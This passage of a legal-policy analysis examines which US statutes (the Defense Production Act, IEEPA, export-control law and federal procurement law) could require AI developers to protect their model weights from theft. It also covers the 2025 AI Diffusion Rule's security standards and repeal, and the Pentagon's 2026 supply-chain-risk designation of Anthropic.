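The Institute for Law & AI was less worried about the order's legality. It considered two popular objections legally dubious, namely that the Act is about production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency. But it found the order's indefinite duration unusual, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies.

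No one had sued over the order when the Institute wrote, and Trump revoked it before a court could rule on it. The government would probably have won on the security questions. Even after *Loper Bright*, judges respect discretion that Congress grants in plain words, and section 705 contains the words "in his discretion." A one-time survey about weight security looks very safe legally, though quarterly reports with no end date are somewhat riskier.

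Section 705 gives the president almost no basis for requiring companies to secure their model weights. It lets the president obtain information, require reports and records, conduct inspections, and take testimony. An inspector could perhaps record that a data center's doors were unlocked, but couldn't use section 705 to order the company to lock them.

### Whether a priority order could compel security work

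Title I is more coercive because it lets the government make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work, even if the company has never sold it anything. The agency places a "rated" order, marked DO or, for the most urgent needs, DX. Rated orders take priority over all unrated ones, and DX orders over DO orders. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued a rule on such orders for energy. Companies must accept them, with some exceptions, and willful violations are a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

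Suppose the Pentagon placed a rated order for access to a model and required the developer to run it from isolated storage, with vetted staff. A developer that already sold this kind of service would probably have to comply, and the Pentagon would pay. But the requirement would cover only the copy that served the Pentagon. The developer could leave the copies that served commercial customers and its own researchers where they were, and a thief could still get the model by stealing one of those.

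The Pentagon could instead try to order security for all the developer's weights. But Commerce's rules let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. AI companies sell access to models, and guarding their own servers is not a service they perform for customers. A court might also question what the government was buying.

Title I would be more useful for a developer that wanted to improve its security but couldn't get the equipment. The government could give the developer's orders for specialized hardware or construction priority over other buyers' orders, without requiring anything of the developer.

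The power to allocate could be much harsher. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, which could include isolated storage and vetted staff. Without chips, a developer can't train a new model. Guidance from the federal committee that coordinates these powers lists protection against cyberattacks among their permitted uses. However, the Institute called the idea unprecedentedly aggressive. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. After the IEEPA tariff ruling, such long disuse would count against the government.

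The most useful precedent for the government may be Trump's 2020 order, which declared meat-processing plants critical infrastructure and directed them to stay open during the pandemic. Biden left the order in place. Mehra thinks it also went beyond the Act. Even so, keeping a plant open produces more meat, which is the kind of thing the Act is for, while isolating a server produces nothing and may well slow the company down.

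In early 2026, news organizations reported that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the dispute did not produce a ruling on what Title I can make an AI developer do. A ruling would have been of limited help on security anyway, because the dispute was about the military's access to the models rather than protecting them from theft.

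### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Order 14110 also included a duty for companies that rent out computing power over the internet, such as Amazon and Microsoft. This duty was based on IEEPA, the emergency statute on foreign transactions. The White House (2023) notified Congress of this part on the day Biden signed the order, as IEEPA requires. Biden relied on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

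The order told Commerce to propose rules with two main requirements:

- A cloud company would report to Commerce whenever a foreign person used its servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and a cluster of the size described above.
- Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records such as names, payment details and internet addresses. The American company would be responsible for making sure they did.

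Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not made it final when Trump revoked the order.

IEEPA fits this duty better than the DPA fits a duty to secure weights, because renting servers to a foreign customer is a foreign transaction and the emergency was about foreign hackers using American infrastructure. But the duty covers someone else's conduct, so it would not make a developer protect its own weights. It might also have missed a thief who rented American servers to run a stolen model, because the reports covered only training. The identity checks might have helped catch the thief if he used a foreign reseller and lacked convincing false papers.

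### A statute that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent provisions, which do not include section 705 or the main powers in Titles I and III.

The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again for several weeks in the fall of 2025. Congress has since kept it alive with short extensions:

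| When Congress acted | New expiration date |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension of the Act is section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December 2026, Titles I, III and VII were all still in force but were days from expiring. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years and change some of its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

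Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the 2025 lapse. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts they had already awarded. Surveys are not issued under such contracts, so if BIS had finished its AI reporting rule in 2024 and Trump had kept it, companies would have had a good argument in October 2025 that they could skip the next quarterly report.

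### How each kind of measure ends

Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, one of the first orders of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He did not have to consult anyone or give companies notice, so the order was easier to undo than other measures.

| Measure | Steps to undo it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
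| Executive order or memorandum | The president signs a new one | A day |
| Proposed rule | The agency withdraws it, or simply never finishes it | A day, or no action at all |
| Final rule | The agency proposes a repeal, takes comments, explains why it has changed its mind, publishes the repeal, and defends it if someone sues | Often a year or more |
| Contract | The agency ends the contract for the government's convenience and pays for work already done, or lets the contract run out | Days to stop work, months to settle the bill |
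| Statute | Both houses of Congress pass a repeal and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto | Usually years, if it happens |

Revoking an order doesn't cancel the statute behind it. After January 2025, Commerce had no instruction to collect reports from AI developers, but it kept the power to survey industries. As long as the DPA is in force, a president who wants to know how well AI companies guard their weights could have BIS send them another survey without a new law. A final rule also stays in force after the order that led to it is revoked, until the agency repeals the rule. If BIS had finished the reporting rule before Trump took office, his administration would have had to repeal the rule as well as revoke the order to end the reporting requirement.

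A final rule is easier to undo than the table suggests. The DPA exempts its rules from the usual rulemaking statute and generally requires only 30 days for comments, so the Trump administration could have repealed a finished reporting rule fairly quickly. An agency can also announce that it won't enforce a rule while it works on the repeal, as Commerce did with its 2025 export rule on model weights. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can void a recent rule by majority vote with the president's signature. The agency then can't issue substantially the same rule unless a new law authorizes it.

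Congress can also block a rule before it is final. The stopgap law that extended the DPA barred the White House budget office from finishing a rule on federal grants before December 11, 2026.

Statutes are normally the hardest policies to undo because repeal needs so many votes, but the Defense Production Act's main powers expire unless Congress extends them. Opponents can therefore end those powers without a majority by preventing a vote on the next extension, and Congress's other disagreements nearly always make this somewhat easier.

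### Planning security around a duty that may not last

Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. A reporting duty can start and stop in that time without wasting much money, because the company mainly loses some staff time. A duty to protect weights would waste more if it ended that soon, because companies might need several years to put the more demanding measures on RAND's scale in place.

Suppose an isolated storage system costs $200 million and lasts five years. If the law requires it for all five, the company pays $40 million per year of compliance. If the next president ends the duty after fifteen months, that rises to $160 million per year. A competitor that spent those fifteen months asking for extensions would have saved nearly all of the $200 million. The government does not normally refund what a company spent to obey a rule that is later repealed.

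A company that expects a duty to be short-lived will therefore tend to do the cheap parts first. It can write policies, turn on access logs and train staff within months, and put off rebuilding its data centers until after the next election. But the expensive parts matter most against foreign intelligence services.

A company still has reasons to spend the money, because its weights are worth a great deal to it and an isolated system keeps protecting them after the legal duty ends. A later president or Congress might also bring the duty back. But these reasons apply even without an order, so an order that may soon disappear gives a company only modestly more reason to spend.

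Contracts give the companies that have them better protection against the risk. If the government cancels a contract for its own convenience, it generally pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping. A developer that builds secure storage under such a contract can therefore recover much of its spending even if a new administration loses interest, while one that builds it because of an executive order bears the whole loss.

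## The 2025 export rule on model weights

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration put into effect an export rule with detailed security standards for AI model weights. A company storing the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) in a foreign data center would have had to meet those standards or get a license. This requirement would not have applied to weights kept in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, formally repealed it on November 19, 2026.

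### What counts as an export

The rule's main legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, ECRA authorizes the president to regulate exports of technology and other items, mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and decides which exports need a license, under detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Unlike the DPA, ECRA has no expiration date.

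An item can be a physical product, software or "technology." The statute defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of another item (quoted in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Weights fit this definition fairly well, because nobody can use a trained model without them.

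Exporting an item means sending it out of the country. This has long included transferring software abroad or making it available for download there, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer that copies its weights to its own server in Ireland is therefore exporting them, even though it still owns them. BIS traditionally did not count letting a foreigner use software on an American server as an export, but it departed from that position in its 2026 letter to Anthropic.

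Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also legally counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. US citizens, green-card holders and refugees don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa does.

Commerce can impose export controls quickly. ECRA exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirement to publish a draft and take comments, because months of warning would let foreign buyers stock up. BIS often issues an "interim final rule," which binds companies immediately, and takes comments afterward. The water utilities' complaint that EPA had skipped public comments would therefore fail against an export rule. The exemption also removes the usual right to sue over an arbitrary rule, although a company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its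 statute.

### Which models the rule covered

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly limited how much advanced computing hardware could go to most countries. It also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, as item 4E091.

The control covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Biden's 2023 reporting order had used almost the same threshold. Another law firm's summary, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, describes three exceptions:

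- Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt.
- A closed model built on an open one was exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model.

Under the last exception, the threshold would rise as open models improved. There is little point in guarding weights that are no better than those a foreign government can download for free. A developer could also escape the control by publishing its model, but a company that makes its money by selling access would be unlikely to do that just to avoid building secure storage.

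The rule also applied to some foreign developers. A French company that trained a sufficiently large model on American chips would have needed a license or a license exception to send the weights from France to Brazil.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send covered weights or advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. How Commerce treated an export depended heavily on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters.

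| Recipient's headquarters | Advanced chips | Covered weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No license for delivery within the group, after some paperwork | No license if the storage site met the security standards and was outside the embargoed countries |
| Most other countries | License usually granted until the country reached its cap; small orders exempt | License usually denied |
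| China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes | License usually denied | License usually denied |

The standard cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

BIS wrote that sending advanced models abroad raised the risk of theft and that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country. But it acknowledged that American developers might need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. So it allowed companies from the allied group to do this without a license, provided they protected the weights.

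### The security standards

The standards are in a supplement to the rule, whose text appears in an online archive of AI laws, AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A company that used the exception for weights had until January 15, 2026, to meet them. The main requirements were:

- Store the weights "on dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations."
- Work out how much data each interface to the weights legitimately needs to send, and make it "unable to exceed the rate established for the interface's legitimate functionality."
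- If a thief could extract the weights through an interface within six months at that rate, allow access "only through a narrow, well-defined API," meaning a fixed set of permitted requests.
- Meet FedRAMP High, the federal standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year.
- Install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering."
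- Have guards on patrol at all hours, or alarms with a 15-minute response time. "No windows permitted in server core areas."
- Vet everyone who can enter the data center unescorted, and exclude anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.
- Run "a comprehensive program for detecting, assessing, disclosing, and managing insider threats."

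The six-month test is stricter than it sounds. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in six months (about 15.8 million seconds) at 127 kilobytes per second, which is much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Any interface that could send data faster than this would have needed the narrow API.

On RAND's scale, most of these measures belong to SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The limits on output come from SL4, although the rule didn't say that hardware had to enforce them. A company that met the standards would still have been vulnerable to a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. But the standards covered "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training," which a rule about weights alone would have missed. The outside assessor was also an improvement on the self-certification that worked badly for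 water systems.

Companies that wanted many chips for data centers outside the allied group could apply for advance approval as "validated end users" if they certified that they would follow all the conditions in the same supplement. An American company with the broadest version of this status had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. Validated end users would have had to secure their data centers even if they had no frontier model.

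### Weights stored at home

A US company that stored its weights at home and exported nothing had no duty under the rule to secure them. BIS wanted to ensure that the weights of top American models "are stored outside the United States only under stringent security conditions," and it set no conditions for weights inside the country. The license requirement covered "in-country" transfers, but in export law this means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

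One possible exception was that the supplement required "the VEU's datacenters" (VEU stands for validated end user) to meet the security standards, without expressly limiting this to data centers abroad. Commerce might have argued that a company with this status also had to secure its American sites. But the status existed to let companies receive exports at specific data centers, and nobody needs an export license to deliver chips within the United States. A company could also have avoided the issue by not applying for the status.

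The rule could have applied inside American laboratories through deemed exports, because many of their researchers are foreign. But BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country. The regulations define these as people employed for at least a year, along with some full-time contractors. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco developer could therefore have accessed the weights without a license. The developer would have needed a license to give a visiting foreign student or short-term foreign consultant the same access.

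An operator following the vetting standard could not have let a former Chinese government employee into an Irish data center unescorted. Oddly, the rule would not have required any vetting if the same person had taken a permanent job in California and opened the weights there.

### How the rule ended

Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. BIS had delayed compliance so that they could study the rule and comment on it, but the delay also gave the new administration time to drop the rule before it affected anyone. On May 13, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), industry and US allies had protested the rule.

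Sources disagree about whether this was a repeal. AGORA labels the rule "now defunct," but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned clients a year after the announcement that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce's own press release added to the confusion. GAO noted that the web version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one.

Commerce confirmed Pillsbury's account in January 2026, when it told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking removed it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (2026), a page in the government's online edition of the code, still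 showed the exception for weights and its security conditions on August 7.

GAO also decided in May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion about whom to prosecute. GAO replied that a blanket refusal to enforce changed companies' obligations in practice. The decision did not make Commerce enforce the export rule. But Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a company that ignored the export rule was taking some risk. The risk was probably small, since the company could say it had relied on Commerce's announcement.

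BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which was published in the Federal Register and took effect that day. Michael Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) that BIS deleted the control on weights, the definition of model weights, the country caps and the validated end-user program for data centers. The security standards had by then been formally binding for ten months, although BIS says the old rule "has never been enforced."

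### What replaced it

The November 2026 rule is about chips and computing power. It has three main parts:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips.
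- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

BIS kept a few pieces of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, but did not replace the control on weights. BIS (2026) announced the new rule as a way to stop foreign companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on chip shipments, and did not mention weights. Data centers must now investigate their customers thoroughly, but the rule does not require them to protect models from theft.

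The Commerce Department can still restrict a single company's exports by private letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called that order "a remarkable contrast" with the administration's previously hands-off approach to AI model exports.

### Whether export law can make a company guard its weights

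The Institute for Law & AI ranked export controls just behind the DPA, but for security they are arguably the better choice. ECRA is recent, covers intangible information, and exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, which is also the purpose of requiring companies to secure model weights. It applies whether or not a company has a federal contract. The DPA's information power only lets the government ask about security, whereas Commerce can refuse an export license until a company improves its security.

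Export law also included security conditions before 2025. Since 2016, a company that stores controlled technology abroad under strong end-to-end encryption has generally not counted as exporting it, which gives companies a reason to encrypt. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same approach on a larger scale by letting a company skip the license if it built secure storage. A company that built such storage in Dublin might then have used the same design in Virginia, because running two different systems is expensive.

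The main objection is that export law regulates transfers, and a developer whose weights are stolen hasn't transferred them. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights from a server in Virginia, the spies are the ones who have exported them illegally. The developer might be liable if it carelessly left the weights where anyone abroad could download them, but otherwise it could comply with export law while protecting its weights badly.

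A developer could also have avoided the standards by keeping all its weights in the United States. This might have improved security somewhat, since fewer copies in fewer places are easier to guard. But a spy would probably first target the leading developers' main sites, which are in the United States.

Deemed exports offer the best way around the objection. Commerce could control weights again and drop the exemption for permanent employees. A developer would then need licenses to give its foreign researchers access to the weights, and Commerce could attach conditions, as it commonly does when it licenses companies to share technology with foreign staff. It might require isolated storage, access logs and vetting, all inside the United States. Such conditions would oblige any developer that gave foreign staff access to secure its weights.

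It would also be clumsy. The duty would depend on whom a company employs, even though American employees can steal weights too and hackers don't need an employee's help. Some developers would shut foreign researchers out of important work or not hire them. The farther the conditions went beyond what those researchers could access, the more easily a company could argue that Commerce was using an export license as a pretext to regulate its whole security system. If the conditions stayed close to that access, the government would have a fairly strong case.

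### The developer that exports nothing

Suppose the developer with no federal contract keeps all its weights in Virginia. Even if the Trump administration had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the developer would only have had to keep the weights from short-term foreign workers and visitors. It would not have had to isolate the weights or vet its permanent staff.

If the company had copied the weights to a data center in Dublin to serve European customers faster, it would have had to either follow the security standards there at its own expense or apply for a license. Since November 19, 2026, it has generally been able to make that copy without doing either.

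A president who wanted to use export law to secure the Virginia site would have to restore the control on weights, end the employee exemption and put security conditions in the licenses. Commerce could do this without publishing a draft. The developer could still avoid the conditions by giving only Americans and green-card holders access to the weights.

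## Security terms in federal contracts, and the blacklisting of Anthropic

The federal government can require a supplier to protect its AI models as a term of the contract. It needs much less legal authority to do this than to regulate the public, because the supplier agrees to the terms. But a company can refuse the contract, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rejected the Pentagon's terms on how the military could use its models. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by December two courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the designation was legal.

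### The president as buyer

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lawyers call the Procurement Act, is meant to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. It lets the president issue "policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used this power to add many requirements to federal contracts, including rules on discrimination, wages and sick leave.

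Courts mostly allowed this. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Jimmy Carter deny large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The court required only a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and economical, efficient purchasing. But in 1996 the same court struck down an order by President Bill Clinton against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed companies to replace strikers permanently.

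A requirement to protect the product that the government is buying easily passes the *Kahn* test, since an agency that pays for a model doesn't want a foreign intelligence service to have tampered with it. When agencies buy ordinary commercial products, procurement law generally limits them to clauses that a statute or executive order requires, or that are normal in commercial deals. Isolated storage for model weights is not yet a normal commercial term, so without a new statute, agencies would generally need an executive order to require it.

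### Whose secrets the existing programs protect

The Pentagon already has two large security programs for contractors. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program covers unclassified information and has three levels. Companies with only routine contract information must meet 15 basic requirements. Those with more sensitive material, called controlled unclassified information, generally must meet 110, including multifactor login and access limits. The third level adds 24 requirements meant to protect against state hackers. Some companies may assess themselves, while others need an outside or government assessor. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into new contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years.

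A contractor that lies about its security can lose the contract and also face liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. In 2025, the defense contractor Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements.

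The National Industrial Security Program covers companies that hold classified information. To join, a company must be sponsored by an agency or by a contractor already in the program. Its senior managers need security clearances, and the company must run an insider-threat program, limit foreign influence over its classified work and report suspicious contacts. The government pays for the background investigations. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance this way after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025, its Claude models received authorization at FedRAMP High, the cloud standard that the AI Diffusion Rule had used.

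These programs would be a good starting point for a duty to secure model weights, but they protect the government's information rather than the company's. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A developer's commercial weights don't normally meet any of these conditions. They also don't count as controlled unclassified information just because the Pentagon is a customer. As with a rated order under the Defense Production Act, a developer could therefore secure the military's copy without improving security for its commercial copies.

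### The AI security terms Congress ordered

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, is meant to close part of this gap. It orders the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and provides for the Pentagon to make contractors follow them through its procurement rules. The framework has to address:

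- insider threats and staff training
- supply-chain risks such as poisoned training data
- tampering
- theft or accidental exposure of models and data
- monitoring and incident reporting

The requirements are supposed to get stricter as risk increases, so the strictest would apply to the most capable systems, which state hackers most want. The Pentagon is to build on existing standards such as CMMC where it can.

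Section 1513 covers companies that have Pentagon contracts and develop, deploy, store or host the AI in question. It explicitly includes model weights, source code and the methods used to develop a model. It comes much closer to requiring companies to secure model weights than anything in Biden's reporting order.

The contract clauses will determine how much of a developer's business a security requirement covers. If the Pentagon buys access to a model that the developer also sells to the public, the commercial copies contain the same weights. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that the developer must protect every copy, since a theft from any server exposes the model it bought. The developer could reply that the Pentagon bought only a service running on a particular system. The clauses should state which copies are covered, because otherwise a company will probably choose the cheaper interpretation.

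The act required the Pentagon to update Congress on its progress by mid-June 2026 but set no date for the contract clauses to take effect. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a finished framework or proposed a clause. Section 1513 therefore did not yet require any developer to change how it stored its weights.

### Screening staff by nationality

Vetting staff is harder for a company to do on its own initiative than isolating servers, because employment law limits how it may treat foreigners. Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code forbids employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or fire. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently received green cards. This protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, so a developer may generally refuse to hire them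 because of their visa status. But it may not prefer citizens to refugees just because it thinks citizens are safer.

The law makes an exception for discrimination required by a "law, regulation, or executive order" or by a government contract. A contractor can therefore turn away a green-card holder for a job that its contract reserves for US citizens. A president could also bring a company under the exception with an executive order that required it to discriminate, but not with advice in a voluntary framework.

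Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons under export controls, but companies have misjudged this. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had cited those controls to demand unnecessary documents from green-card holders.

A developer that refused to let Chinese-born American citizens work with its weights would very likely violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which makes only a narrow exception for jobs under a federal security program. Without a federal contract, a developer can still check applicants' references and finances and look for undisclosed work for a foreign government, provided it treats all applicants alike. These checks are arguably better security than a rule based on nationality, since citizens can also be spies.

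### What the vaccine cases say about a contractor's other business

President Biden relied on the Procurement Act when he issued Executive Order 14042 on September 9, 2021, which led to a requirement that federal contractors have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The requirement covered employees doing federal work and most others who shared a workplace with them, even if their own jobs had nothing to do with the government.

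States and contractors sued, and three federal appeals courts sided with them at an early stage of the cases:

- The Eleventh Circuit, in Atlanta, ruled in August 2022 that agencies may set the terms a particular project needs, but that the Act does not let a president use contracts for a general public health policy.
- The Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, relied on the major questions doctrine in December 2022. It found no clear permission from Congress for a president to control the medical decisions of so many workers.
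- The Sixth Circuit, in Cincinnati, read the Act more narrowly in January 2023. In its view, a president may make the government's purchasing system more efficient, but that does not include making contractors' own workforces more efficient.

The Ninth Circuit, in San Francisco, disagreed in April 2023. It held that the major questions doctrine did not apply to the president's own actions and that healthier contractors would save the government money. Biden revoked the mandate in May, and the court later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. Appeals courts later split in the same way over Biden's minimum wage for contractors, so the limits of the Act still depend partly on where a company sues.

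A president who ordered contractors to secure all their model weights would be in a better position than Biden was with his vaccine mandate. The order would affect a few companies, whereas federal contractors as a whole employ about a fifth of American workers. It would also concern the product itself, since tampering makes a model worse, while vaccinating engineers doesn't change the code they write. Tampering during training would affect every copy, including the government's, so an agency has good reason to care about the developer's main training cluster even if no federal work happens there.

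Theft is again harder than tampering to tie to the government's needs. But a thief can study the stolen weights to find inputs that make the model fail or ignore its instructions, then use those inputs against the government's copy. An agency therefore has a direct interest in the security of commercial copies of the same model.

The argument does not cover a model that has no connection with what the government buys. If a developer sells the Pentagon a small translation model, an order to isolate the weights of its unreleased frontier model looks like regulation through a contract, and would probably fail under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981) suggests a similar limit on the government's power over indirect suppliers. In that case, the Fourth Circuit held that the government could not impose its anti-discrimination rules for contractors on an insurance company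 merely because the company insured some contractors.

### Turning down the contract

A developer that doesn't like the security terms can decline the contract. It then doesn't have to follow them and loses only the business. Its obligations also end when a contract ends, although duties to protect information it already holds may continue.

The government can also buy elsewhere, because the Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that it may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. If every other good supplier accepts the security terms, a company that declines may lose government sales to them for years. But if only one company has the best model, that company may have more bargaining power than the government.

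A president might try to pressure a company that refuses to sign by barring it from all federal contracts. The normal procedure, debarment, requires notice and a cause such as fraud or serious failure to perform, and refusing to sign is not such a cause. Under the supply-chain laws, the Pentagon could use a quicker procedure that gives the company less protection, and it did so against Anthropic in 2026.

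### Anthropic's two restrictions

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon agreed to these prohibitions by contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

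In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance with AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the administration's title for the defense secretary) gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

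In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology," but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

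Hegseth's announcement went much further than refusing to buy from Anthropic. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting, and a cloud company with military customers from hosting Claude. The district court called the announcement a "secondary boycott" because it tried to cut Anthropic off by threatening the companies that did business with Anthropic.

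### The two designations

The Pentagon made the designation formal on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) stressed the difference between them in its appeal brief. The difference matters because the statutes are worded differently and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each one in a different court. Under the 2018 law, companies have 60 days to file a challenge in the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

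| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do to a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
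| What the government can protect | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the department had used the rarely invoked 2018 law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

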